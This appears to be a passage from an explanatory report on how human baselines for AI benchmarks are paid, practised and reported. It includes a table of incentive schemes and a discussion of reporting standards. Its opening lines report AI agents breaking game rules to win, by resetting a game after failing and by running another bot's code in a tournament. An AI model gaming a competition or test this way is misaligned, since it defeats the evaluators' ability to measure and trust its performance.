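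AI systems playing to win have sometimes broken the rules. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents tried to reset the game after a failed submission. GPT-6 Astra ran a leading human-written bot during a tournament, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026).

### Pay and practice in human baselines

A human baseline, the score people achieve on a test that researchers also give to an AI system, can mislead in the same way if the people had little reason to try. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews how studies of people making decisions with AI pay their participants, and *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes the bonuses used in collecting one set of human data. The table compares some of these payments with contest rules.

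| Payment | Similar contest rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $2 | No prize | Little financial reason to do more than finish |
| £0.50 bonus per correct answer | Pay per point | A reason to try on every question |
| $1, plus $5 for accuracy above 65% | Pass mark | Little reason to try once the bonus is certain or out of reach |
| £5, plus £3 for the top 50 | Rank prize | A reason to take risks if fewer than half will win |

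Pay doesn't always make much difference. *ChatBench* (2025), which studied people answering questions with a chatbot's help, ran a pilot with 100 participants and no reward for correct answers, then another with 60 participants who were rewarded for them. The reward seemed to make people try slightly harder, but it did not change the overall results much. Motivation may matter more in longer or more tedious tests.

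Promises of money seem to have even less effect on AI. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found that offering the models money had no detectable effect on their performance. For a fair comparison, pay therefore matters mainly for the human participants.

Paying for correct answers also gives people a reason to cheat. Belotti and colleagues calculated that at $0.25 per correct answer, every model they tested would earn more than it cost to run. Online participants could therefore profit by having a model answer for them, and a human baseline collected without supervision might partly reflect AI performance.

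Readers often can't check any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the test conditions and the resources participants could use. It also asks for any differences between the human and AI tests.

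How much people practiced is one difference worth reporting. Suppose people average 60% on a test when they are new to it and paid a flat fee, but 75% when they have practiced for a day and are rewarded for each correct answer. An AI system that scores 70% would beat the first group and lose to the second, so its developers could truthfully report either result.
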